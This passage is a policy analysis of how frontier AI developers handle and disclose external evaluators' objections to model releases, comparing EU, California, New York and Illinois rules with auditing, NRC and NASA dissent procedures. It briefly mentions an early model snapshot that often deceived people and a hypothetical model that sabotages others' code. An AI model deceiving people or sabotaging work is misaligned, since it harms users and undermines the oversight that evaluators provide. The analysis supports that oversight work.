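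On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published an open letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, the SAG and another advisory council, denying that they had mishandled sensitive information. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they write that Korbak tried to follow the company's policies on working with the investigators, which OpenAI was still developing during the investigation. Balesni had been discussing industry-wide safety commitments with outsiders and says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang's case concerned an executive's email that she says she opened by accident and reported within minutes. OpenAI defended the firings on 9 October, saying that the three had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns, according to Bot Mutiny.

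Outsiders can't tell from these accounts whether the dismissals were justified. A company has to be able to discipline people who leak its secrets, and OpenAI may have evidence it hasn't published. But the letter's request for clear rules on working with outside safety organisations is reasonable whoever is right about the firings. The letter also expressed a fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to stop working with METR. That has not happened. In November, OpenAI announced embedded assessments with METR and three other organisations.

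There is disagreement inside the companies for evaluators to hear about. More than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that many employees no longer believe the most powerful unreleased models can be released safely (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several employees of frontier AI companies thought their executives were out of touch with how severe the risks were.

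An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down even if that put it at a disadvantage. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could delay releases.

The article is good evidence that the disagreement exists, but not of how common it is. Its sources are anonymous, some work outside the two companies, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a journalist. The article also doesn't establish whether any of them used a formal reporting channel, what answer they got, or whether an external evaluator had raised the same concern.

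### Whether whistleblower laws protect evaluators

SB 53's whistleblower protections do not extend to external evaluators. They apply to a developer's "covered employees", whom Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* describes as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Many other employees don't qualify either. The Assembly's analysis shows that legislators deliberately excluded outsiders, removing contractors from the protections while amending the bill.

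A covered employee is protected only if both the concern and its recipient qualify. According to FindLaw, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* limits such risks to those in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Apollo's advice against deploying the early version of Claude Opus 4 would probably not have qualified on grounds of danger, since Apollo thought the model too weak to cause a catastrophe.

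The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate. Evaluators and journalists aren't on the list, so the law would not protect an employee who took the same concern to METR or Axios.

An employee who thinks a public risk report is misleading might have a stronger case, because SB 53 prohibits false or misleading statements. But the law exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. That exemption would probably cover most disputes between a developer and an evaluator over the strength of evidence.

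California also has an older whistleblower law that applies to every industry. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, this law covers employees but not contractors, and only when they report violations of the law. It restrains employers, and developers don't employ METR's staff. A developer could respond to an evaluator's report by not inviting the evaluator back, and the evaluator would struggle to prove that the report was the reason.

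European law protects a broader group of people. The EU's whistleblower directive covers contractors, subcontractors and suppliers, among others, according to the appendix to OpenAI's policy. An evaluator under contract would probably be covered too, but only when reporting breaches of EU law.

| Rule | Whom it protects | What they can report | Does it protect external evaluators? |
|---|---|---|---|
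| California's SB 53 | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | Dangers from a catastrophic risk, or violations of the law | No |
| California's general whistleblower law | Employees | Violations of the law | Not against the developer |
| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors, suppliers and others | Breaches of EU law | Probably, if they work under contract |
| OpenAI's policy | Staff and "anyone else providing services to OpenAI" | Misconduct and AI safety concerns | Apparently |
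| Anthropic's policy | Staff | Breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | Possibly |

The two company policies may therefore offer American evaluators more than California law does. OpenAI doesn't name evaluators in its policy, but testing a model looks like a service to the company. Whether Anthropic's policy covers evaluators depends on a separate document about reporting breaches. AIWI read an earlier version of that document and thought evaluation organisations seemed to be among those who could use the channel, but Anthropic has since revised the document. Either company could settle the question by naming evaluators explicitly.

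Charnock and colleagues want contracts to include confidentiality exceptions for whistleblowing and to protect evaluators from retaliation by the developer. They also want evaluators protected from retaliation by their own employers. An evaluation organisation that needs access to a company's models might be tempted to silence an employee whose report could end that access.

### Whether outside escalation would deter developers

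As long as most embedded assessments are voluntary, a company worried that an evaluator might report it to the government can choose not to invite one. Charnock and colleagues concede that this may make it hard to establish a route for escalating objections to the government until assessments become compulsory.

The proposal is to escalate in tiers. The evaluator first takes the objection to the senior employee, then to the oversight body, and goes to the government only in exceptional cases. This gives the company at least two chances to correct a mistake, fix the problem or explain why it disagrees before the government is involved. In the monitoring example, the dispute would probably end at the first tier, since closing the gap would be easier than arguing about it before the oversight body.

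This is a good answer for a company that expects to resolve most objections, but it won't reassure one that expects to reject a serious warning and go ahead. But a company that refuses evaluators still faces some outside scrutiny. OpenAI tells its staff that they can report to a government authority without notifying the company, and SB 53 protects some employees who do so. Letting evaluators do the same would add to a risk that developers already face.

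Each tier adds time, which an evaluator objecting to a release may not have. Apollo received its first snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before the launch. If each tier had 30 days to respond, an objection to that release would have reached the board after the launch. Objections to a planned release would need much shorter deadlines, or a rule that the company waits for the board's answer before launching.

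## What laws and government agreements require developers to write down

No law in the European Union, California, New York or Illinois clearly requires a developer to tell the public that an evaluator advised against a release. The European rules come closest, because developers must tell a regulator, the European Commission's AI Office, how evaluators' input affected the decision to go ahead. The American state laws only require developers to publish the extent to which evaluators took part, which a company can do without mentioning that the evaluators objected.

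The table compares these laws with the White House accord that six AI companies signed in September 2026.

| Question | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Illinois's SB 315 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When does it apply? | Duties under the AI Act since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | California since January 2026, New York from January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 | Signed September 2026, not binding |
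| Must developers use outsiders? | Yes, to test models, with two exceptions | No | Yes, to audit compliance | Yes, as auditors |
| Must they disclose that they used evaluators? | Yes, to the AI Office | Yes, to the public | Yes, to the public | No known duty |
| Must they record a negative recommendation and their answer? | Partly | No | No | No known duty |
| How long must they keep the record? | Ten years for evaluations and safeguards | In California, five years for redacted material | Five years for redacted material, longer for audit reports | No known rule |
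| What is the maximum penalty? | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York | $1 million, then $3 million | None known |

### When European rules require outside testing

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that are capable enough to pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it doesn't conclusively prove compliance with the Act. Most of the relevant companies have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and the others must show compliance in some other way.

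Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires signatories to have qualified, independent external evaluators test a model as part of the full risk assessment before release. A company can skip outside testing only if the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and could not find anyone qualified. In the second case, it must treat the lack of outside testing as a source of uncertainty when it judges the risk. This requirement is much firmer than the promises in companies' own frameworks to use evaluators "as appropriate", because a company that skips outside testing has to explain in writing which exception applied.

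Evaluators must also get enough time. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. Apollo had at most 12 days, weekends included, with Claude Opus 4.6.

The AI Office is also working on how to decide which evaluators count as independent. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October 2026, describes a proposed system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and on how free they are from a developer's financial, managerial or operational influence. Such scores would make it harder for a company to satisfy the Code by choosing an evaluator that is unlikely to object.

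After release, signatories must give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is similar enough to one already judged safe. Under Measure 3.5, a company cannot delay or block publication of these evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing a finding would itself increase the risk. OpenAI's sample contract clauses set no deadline for approval. The 30-business-day limit covers only models on the market, so it doesn't help an evaluator who wants to publish a warning about an unreleased snapshot.

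### What the AI Office learns about a disagreement

A signatory must normally give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases a model. The report resembles a system card but is more detailed, and it can be redacted only where national security law requires it. Measure 7.2 requires the company to justify the risk and describe how it decided to proceed, including "whether and how input from independent external evaluators" informed the decision.

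Of the provisions in the four laws, this one comes closest to requiring companies to record disagreement, but a company could still satisfy it with a vague answer. If an evaluator advised waiting and the company went ahead, the company could write that outside testing had "informed" its decision, which would be true if an executive had read the results. A candid account of *how* the testing informed the decision would mention the advice, but the Code doesn't explicitly require the company to state what the evaluator recommended or to respond to it.

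The evaluator's own report could fill the gap. Measure 7.4 requires signatories to include any available reports from their external evaluators, but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. A restrictive contract can therefore limit what both the regulator and the public see. A company may deliver the full Model Report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith. In the meantime, the company must send its reasons for proceeding but need not send the evaluators' reports, so the AI Office may read the company's account of a dispute three weeks before the evaluator's.

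The Code requires signatories to report test results in more detail than advice. Under Measure 7.3, they must report all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, explain how scores compare across versions of the model, and supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If these rules had applied in May 2025, the AI Office should have been able to see that nobody had run Apollo's tests on the final version of Claude Opus 4. The Code would have covered Apollo's concern, because it lists loss of control as a risk that every signatory must assess and names deception as a possible cause.

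### How long the European record lasts and who can see it

Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after a model's release. They must also keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment, but the ten-year rule comes before this requirement in the text and doesn't clearly apply to it. They can wait until the AI Office asks before gathering the information about these decisions in one place, and by then the people involved might have left or forgotten why they rejected an objection.

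Signatories must publish a summary of the Model Report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary must include high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, but it need not describe the evaluators' input. Signatories can also remove sensitive commercial information.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that developers make important judgments about what "safe" means and when to stop testing, but don't have to disclose them as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. Her complaint is a little too broad for companies that have signed the Code, because they must justify their criteria for acceptable risk to the AI Office and keep track of key decisions. But it fairly describes what the public can see. Evaluators often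 object to these judgments about safety and testing.

The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum fine as 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. The Commission can fine a company for infringing the Act, or for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information when the AI Office formally asks for it. If the AI Office suspected that a Model Report had glossed over an objection, it could therefore request the correspondence, and the Commission could fine the company for a misleading answer alone.

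The AI Office sent its first formal requests under this power on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for companies whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The European Commission still says informal "compliance dialogues" are its first choice. These may well get better answers than a legal demand, but outsiders are unlikely to learn whether they covered a developer overruling an evaluator.

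### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks (Business and Professions Code, section 22757.12). When they release a new model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their risk assessments, the results and how far third-party evaluators were involved.

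A developer that used no evaluators can comply by saying so. One that did use them could disclose their involvement by writing that an outside organisation had tested an early version of the model for deception, even if that organisation had urged the company not to release the model. As Brundage and colleagues point out, public information rarely shows whether somebody softened or withheld a negative finding, and this disclosure wouldn't change that.

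The duty to summarise results is more useful. If an evaluator's test formed part of the company's own assessment of catastrophic risk, the company would have to summarise a bad score, but it would not have to say that the evaluator considered the score disqualifying. An objection like Apollo's to Claude Opus 4 might not be covered at all, because Apollo had ruled out catastrophe.

A company that claimed its evaluators had endorsed a release when they had opposed it would probably violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements. Leaving out their opposition is harder to punish, particularly given the law's good-faith exemption. If a company redacts a required document, it must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the removed material for five years.

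New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the New York, California and Illinois laws as sharing one core template. Like California, New York requires large developers to describe how they use third parties, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes this as a commitment that developers define for themselves. Neither New York nor California requires an audit. The main difference for a developer with a poor record is that New York's maximum penalty rises to $3 million after the first violation.

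### The annual audit in Illinois

Illinois enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. Section 10(c)(2)(C) repeats California's requirement to disclose the extent of evaluators' involvement. Section 10(d) adds a requirement that is new in American law. From 1 January 2028, every large frontier developer must hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance with section 10. A large developer is one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including its affiliates' revenue.

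Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the findings. The auditor must get all the materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the law. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking.

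The auditor checks whether the company followed the law, not whether its models are safe. The law requires a company to comply with its own framework, so whether the audit would expose an overruled objection depends on what the company promised there. If it promised that senior managers would consider every evaluator's recommendation before a release, the auditor can ask for evidence that they did. If it promised only to consult evaluators "as appropriate", the auditor probably has nothing to report. The law therefore gives companies a reason to make vague promises, although an auditor could still criticise a vague policy when assessing the company's internal controls.

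Where a company has materially departed from the law's requirements, the auditor must describe and explain the departure and its rationale, and make any recommendations for improvement. The other states don't require such a written account of a disagreement with the rules. But the company doesn't have to answer the recommendations, and no provision requires the auditor to list the advice that evaluators gave during the year.

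The company must keep the unredacted audit report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. Within 30 days of receiving the report, it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Neither office is entitled to the unredacted version. The company can redact only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. A finding that managers ignored an evaluator would seldom qualify for redaction. These limits are considerably tighter than those in Anthropic's and OpenAI's agreements with METR, which let the companies redact "any non-public information".

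The law sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the public may not see the first report until well into 2028 or later. Qualified auditors may also be scarce. Latham & Watkins expects traditional auditors to lack expertise in AI safety, and safety researchers to lack experience with formal audits.

Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The largest companies may care more about the embarrassment of a critical audit report than about the fine.

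### Models that never reach the market

The main reporting duties in all four laws depend on a release. If a developer cancels a model after an evaluator objects, it doesn't have to publish a transparency report or send the AI Office a Model Report. The same is true if it cancels a model after its own tests, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Illinois's definition of deployment specifically excludes sharing a model for evaluation. Otherwise, a developer would have to publish a report before an evaluator could start work.

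Illinois covers some unreleased models by requiring large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. An evaluator's objection could appear in one of these summaries, but the public could not obtain it because the law exempts the summaries from freedom-of-information requests.

### The White House accord

Under the accord of 29 September 2026, the largest companies should have external auditors a year before Illinois requires them. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

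A company must choose its auditor a month before the standards are due, so it may have to agree on the scope of the audit without knowing what the standards will contain. It could meet the December deadline by signing a contract, and the reported terms of the accord would not require it to disclose what the auditor later finds or to respond if the auditor disagrees with it.

The standards could still require that someone log and answer every negative recommendation. Such a rule would fit well under "internal controls", a financial auditing term for the procedures that stop staff from bypassing a company's rules. Without a penalty, though, an outsider could enforce the rule only by publicising a breach, and would first have to learn of it.

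The accord might also affect compliance in Illinois. Section 17 of SB 315 allows a developer to comply by meeting an equivalent federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated. To qualify, the federal document must *require* independent audits at least as strict as those in Illinois. A voluntary accord would probably not meet that condition, but a later federal rule based on it might.

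### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

In November 2026, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei proposed that Congress go further with legislation requiring frontier developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing and host evaluators inside their laboratories. Although he opposes a general pause, his proposal would let the government block risky training and have developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

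Evaluators' main weakness now is their dependence on the company's goodwill, which a legal right to be on site would reduce. Charnock and colleagues note that American law already provides for on-site inspection of nuclear plants, banks and meat producers. Inspectors in those industries generally work for the government, whereas Anthropic's embedded evaluators come from METR, which Anthropic invited. Europe may move towards the government model. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. The AI Office has also sought expert advice on embedded evaluations through the European Commission's *Call for participants*.

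David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry gains control of its own regulation, often so that established companies can burden their rivals. The suspicion is partly reasonable, because Anthropic already hosts evaluators and a law requiring them would cost it less than it would cost a competitor that has never hosted any. A mandatory waiting period could also protect whichever company was ahead when it began.

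The charge of regulatory capture is less convincing against outside testing and disclosure. A law could exempt small companies, as the three states do by applying their heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A duty to publish evaluators' objections would also expose Anthropic to more embarrassment than it would a company that rarely invites evaluators. Capture would be a more serious problem if companies wrote the standards that evaluators applied. Martino Lena argues that this is already partly true in Europe, where developers' own criteria still help determine compliance.

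### The June 2026 withdrawal

The American government can force a developer to withdraw a model without using any of these laws. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. An external evaluator could only have advised Anthropic to withdraw the models.

An executive order issued the same month had called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is in practice a licensing system. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

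The public knows much less about the government's reasons than about the dates. Export controls exist mainly to protect national security and foreign policy interests, which suggests the general type of concern but not which of the models' abilities raised it. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). To judge the decision, an outsider would need to know whether government evaluators had tested the models, what they found, whether Anthropic disputed the findings, and what changed by 1 July.

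Some secrecy is justified if the concern was that the models could help with an attack. But the government could publish the standard it applied and state whether Anthropic met it by changing the models, adding safeguards or supplying more evidence. Otherwise, other developers can't learn from the case, and outsiders can't tell whether the safety decision was sound or arbitrary.

The AI Office has comparable formal power. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes powers that escalate from requesting documents to evaluating the model itself, and the European Commission adds that the office can require safeguards or request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the office did either, it should already have the company's unredacted reasons for the release, and perhaps the evaluator's report. The public would still depend on the office to explain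 what those documents contained.

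## What a decision record needs so that outsiders can audit it later

Older American rules require written records of disputes between companies and their auditors, inside the nuclear regulator, and inside NASA. These disputes are much like those between AI developers and their evaluators, and developers could copy a feature from each set of rules.

### Auditors who disagree with their clients

Companies publicly traded in the United States must have outside accountants audit their financial statements. A company that dislikes its auditor's opinion might look for a more agreeable auditor. Item 304 of Regulation S-K, part of US securities law, makes it harder to do this without attracting notice.

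The online law library Chan Robles reproduces an older edition of the rule, which requires a company that changes auditor to describe each disagreement that the old auditor would have mentioned in its report if it had stayed unresolved. The company must also state whether its board or audit committee discussed the matter with the auditor. A difference of opinion counts as a disagreement even if the company settled it to the auditor's satisfaction, nobody argued about it, or the auditor expressed it only in conversation. The rule excludes early misunderstandings that disappeared once the auditor had the full facts.

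The former auditor then gets to check the company's account. The company must send it the disclosure by the day of filing and ask for a letter stating whether it agrees and, if not, where it disagrees. The company must file that letter with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). If the auditor refuses to write one, SEC staff instruct the company, in their guidance, to disclose the refusal. Cooley's *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure*, a law firm's checklist, adds that a company has four business days to report the change and must state explicitly if there were no disagreements.

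The letter is the part of Item 304 most worth copying. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account of the gpt-oss review. Under a similar rule, OpenAI would have had to ask METR whether the company's list of adopted recommendations was accurate, and publish METR's answer. Readers would then have both accounts, or know that one was missing.

Item 304 also requires some disclosure after a company changes auditor. Suppose the company and its old auditor disagreed about how to record a sale. If the company soon makes a similar large sale and records it in the way the old auditor would have rejected, it must disclose how the accounts would have looked under the old auditor's method. An AI developer could do the same with a disputed test. OpenAI kept the ProtocolQA test that one gpt-oss reviewer wanted to drop, and it could have published whether its conclusion held without that test.

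The rule has two large gaps. It applies only when the auditor changes, so it doesn't require the company to disclose a disagreement if the auditor loses the argument and stays. It also doesn't require the company to explain why it changed auditor, and the law firm Sidley reports that companies often leave this out. If Anthropic stopped working with Apollo, an equivalent rule would require Anthropic to state whether the two had disagreed and let Apollo correct the statement, but readers still might not learn why the work ended.

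### Dissent at the nuclear regulator and at NASA

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lets its employees and contractors file a "differing professional opinion", which NRC (2015) defines as a conscientious judgment that differs from an established staff view, management decision or policy. An NRC poster describes a separate process, non-concurrence, for objecting to a draft before the agency has settled its position. Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4 resembles a non-concurrence because it came before release, whereas METR usually reviews a risk report after Anthropic has approved it.

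One public case file, the NRC's *DPO-2006-004* (2010), contains these documents among others:

- the original opinion, 13 pages, dated 30 May 2006
- a memo setting up a panel to examine it, 7 July
- the panel's report, 18 October
- the decision, 18 December
- the objector's appeal, 18 January 2007
- a request for a statement of views on the issues still in dispute, 31 January

A reader can tell from this list alone that the panel reported before anyone decided, that the decision took less than seven months, and that the objector did not accept it. Like the NRC, AI developers could keep the dated original from each step instead of writing one account at the end. An auditor could then notice if a reason given for a December decision first appeared in a document from January.

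The public had to wait until May 2010 for that file. The NRC moved much faster in 2017, in a dispute over a backup generator at the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making*, the agency published its decision, along with the objections and the panel's report, 23 days after making it. The objector, Troy Pruett, oversaw the NRC's resident inspectors at every operating nuclear plant in one of its regions. The agency's current directive (NRC, 2023) updates its time goals and adds a rapid process.

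The NRC also gives the objector some control over publication. It publishes summaries of these decisions and releases key records if the person who filed the opinion asks (NRC, 2014). Evaluators' contracts with AI developers, by contrast, usually let the developer decide what the evaluator may publish.

NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) describes a formal dissent as a substantive disagreement with a decision that someone considers contrary to NASA's interests and important enough for timely review by higher management. The dissent can go up level by level to the head of the agency, guided by officials responsible for engineering, safety or health.

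NASA used the name "Dissenting Opinion" until August 2020, according to the change log of its governance handbook (NASA, 2023). NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, a set of slides on an earlier version, describes a memo that the two sides prepared together. The memo defined the issue, listed the agreed facts, and set out both sides' positions with reasons, consequences and recommendations. A representative of each side approved it. It then went to the next manager up, and the manager above that one received notice.

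A joint memo would have made the Claude Opus 4 dispute much easier to follow. Anthropic and Apollo could have recorded that they agreed the early snapshot often deceived people and that nobody had run Apollo's tests on the final model. The open question would have been whether Anthropic's own audit was a good enough substitute for those tests. Notifying the decision-maker's manager also helps, because then the person who rejects an objection isn't the only senior person who knows about it.

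Recording a dissent doesn't guarantee that anyone acts on it. *Stifling Dissent*, by the Project On Government Oversight, found few public examples of American agencies' dissent channels changing a policy or prompting serious reconsideration. It distinguishes channels that only inform leaders of a dissent from channels that investigate it and reach a conclusion, and finds the investigative kind mostly where disputes are technical. AI evaluators' disputes are mostly technical, so developers have good reason to investigate them, not just record them.

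### The ten items

Suppose an evaluator tells a developer on 3 March that its new model sabotages other people's code, and advises the company to wait. The company retrains the model and releases it on 20 March. A year later, an auditor who wants to know whether the company handled the warning properly would need ten things:

1. The evaluator's advice, in its own words and with its date. The auditor can check whether the company summarised the advice fairly and received it before deciding.
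2. The exact version of the model, and what access the evaluator had. The auditor can check whether the results apply to the released model, and whether the evaluator missed something because the company withheld it.
3. The name or job title of the person who decided. The auditor can check whether that person had the authority to decide, and can interview them.
4. The reason for accepting or rejecting each point. The auditor can check whether the company answered all of the advice, and whether its reasons fit the evidence it had at the time.
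5. What the company changed. The auditor can look for the change in the training records and judge whether it addresses the fault.
6. Who tested the changed model, and how. The auditor can check whether the sabotage disappeared in the evaluator's tests or only in the company's.
7. The evaluator's reply to the company's answer. The auditor can check whether the evaluator also considers the matter closed.
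8. Who above the decision-maker received the advice, and when. The auditor can check whether the board could have stepped in before 20 March.
9. What the company removed from the public version, and whether the evaluator thinks it matters. The auditor can check whether the missing material bears on the dispute.
10. A date for looking at the decision again. The auditor can check whether the company did what it promised and whether the warning came true.

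The company should keep this record for advice it follows as well as advice it rejects, as Item 304 requires for settled disagreements. If it recorded only the warnings it rejected, an auditor could not tell whether it rejects one in twenty warnings or nearly all of them.

### Three cases measured against the list

The table applies the list to Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4, the outside review of gpt-oss, and METR's March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It relies only on public documents, chiefly Anthropic's system card, Apollo's later tests, OpenAI's model card, METR's account of the gpt-oss review, and the two editions of METR's review. "Yes" means an auditor could start work from the public information. "Partly" means something the auditor would need is missing, and "no" means nothing useful seems to be public.

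| Item | Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4 | Outside review of gpt-oss | METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice in the evaluator's words, with date | Partly: quoted but undated | Partly: METR's six urgent points, undated | Yes |
| Model version and access | Partly: only "an early snapshot" | Yes | Yes |
| Decision-maker | Partly: known for the level of safeguards, not for the answer to Apollo | Partly: known for the risk finding, not for the recommendations | No |
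| Reasons for each point | Partly: nothing on internal use | Partly: public for three of 11 rejections | Partly: some answers are private |
| What the company changed | Partly: one restored dataset, other changes unspecified | Yes | Yes |
| Who retested | Yes: Apollo, after release | Partly: mostly OpenAI itself | Yes: METR reread the revised report |
| Evaluator's reply | Yes | Partly: from METR only | Yes |
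| Who above the decision-maker knew, and when | No | Partly: the Safety Advisory Group, undated | No |
| Redactions and whether they matter | No | Yes | Yes |
| Follow-up date | No | No | Partly: a promise to look again if the report changed enough |
| **Count** | **2 yes, 5 partly, 3 no** | **3 yes, 6 partly, 1 no** | **6 yes, 2 partly, 2 no** |

The count measures how complete the public record is, not how good the decision was. A company could score ten for a reckless release that it documented carefully, or zero if it took excellent advice and told nobody. The count also weights all ten items equally, although leaving out who made the decision is probably a bigger problem than leaving out a follow-up date.

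Some of the grades are debatable. Anthropic explained at length why it discounted Apollo's results, and a generous grader might give it a "yes" for giving reasons, but its published answer doesn't address Apollo's advice against internal use. The gpt-oss review gets a "partly" for notifying people higher up because METR reports that its recommendations went to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group as well as to the researchers, but gives no date and doesn't mention the company's leadership or board.

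METR's review fares better partly because METR wrote and published both editions itself, and partly because it had a revised argument to recheck rather than a retrained model. METR could reread the argument in days, but retesting a model requires access to it and time on the developer's schedule.

None of the three cases gets a "yes" for recording who made the decision, why, which superiors knew, or when it would be followed up. An evaluator can publish its own advice and reply, but only the company knows who rejected the advice, why, and whom they told. Giving evaluators more freedom to publish would therefore improve the record considerably but leave its most important gaps unfilled.

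The companies may have more of this information on file. Anthropic wrote in the Opus 4 system card that it documents all its evaluation results and risk assessments. An auditor with access to those files might well reach a higher count than a member of the public can.

### What lists, reviews, notices and logs let outsiders check

When a developer lists the recommendations it adopted and declined, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, readers can compare the improvements it claims with the published research. METR did this for its urgent points. But readers can't tell from the developer's list whether the developer left out a recommendation, so they also need a list from the evaluator.

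Charnock and colleagues propose that both the evaluator and the developer publish reports. The evaluator would report at least quarterly and include any recommendations the developer had not yet addressed. The developer would publish a follow-up report saying which recommendations it intended to adopt and how, then report its progress periodically. An auditor could start with any recommendation that the developer marked as done but the evaluator still listed as open.

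Paired reviews, in which an evaluator publishes its opinion before and after a revision, let readers check whether the change satisfied the evaluator who asked for it. The best example is METR's two editions of its Opus 4.6 review. Paired reviews are less useful for learning why a developer refused a change, because the evaluator may not know the reason or be free to share it.

Notifying the board makes it possible to check whether people with more authority could have intervened in time, depending on what the notice contained. Anthropic's executives don't have to include external feedback in their notice, so a copy of it could prove that the directors knew about the decision but not that they knew about the objection. Outsiders don't see the notice, though a company could easily publish its date and a one-line description.

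Time-stamped logs show the order of events. OpenAI kept some thresholds private in the gpt-oss review, but it could have published a hash of the document that contained them before seeing the scores. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a text, and changing a single digit in the document would produce a different string. An auditor who was later shown the document could recalculate the hash and confirm that nobody had changed the thresholds after seeing the scores.

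A company could still cheat by publishing hashes of several different thresholds and later revealing the most convenient one, so someone would have to keep count of the hashes and ask about the others. A hash can also show only that a threshold was set in advance, not that it was sensible.

Anthropic plans much broader logs. Its policy describes an "eyes on everything" state in which it would gather records of all critical AI development activities in one place and use AI to search them. It aims to catch security threats, concerning behaviour by people or AI systems inside the company, and training that departs from its published principles. Disputes with evaluators aren't on that list, but the logs might still show things that nobody outside Anthropic can check now, such as whether its staff kept using the snapshot that Apollo had advised against.

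### Checking the procedure but not the outcome

Anthropic's roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its Responsible Scaling Policy covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes."

If an evaluator objects to a draft risk report, a reviewer could check whether the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer received the objection before approving the report, whether they promptly sent the approved report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and whether Anthropic disclosed each redaction in the public version. A reviewer with no knowledge of virology or machine learning could check all of this from emails and meeting records.

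But the policy doesn't require the two executives to answer the objection, so the reviewer would find that Anthropic had complied whether they skimmed the objection and rejected it within five minutes or spent a month on new experiments.

This review can reasonably leave out outcomes, because a reviewer who reconsidered every scientific judgment would need a team of specialists and would largely repeat METR's work. The weakness is in the procedures the reviewer has to check. If Anthropic wrote the ten items into its policy, the same reviewer could confirm that every objection had a record with correct dates, without deciding who had the better argument.

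The policy doesn't commit Anthropic to publishing the compliance reviewer's findings. It also doesn't give the Long-Term Benefit Trust a say in choosing this reviewer, although the trust must approve the outside reviewers of risk reports. Anthropic could easily add both provisions to the policy.

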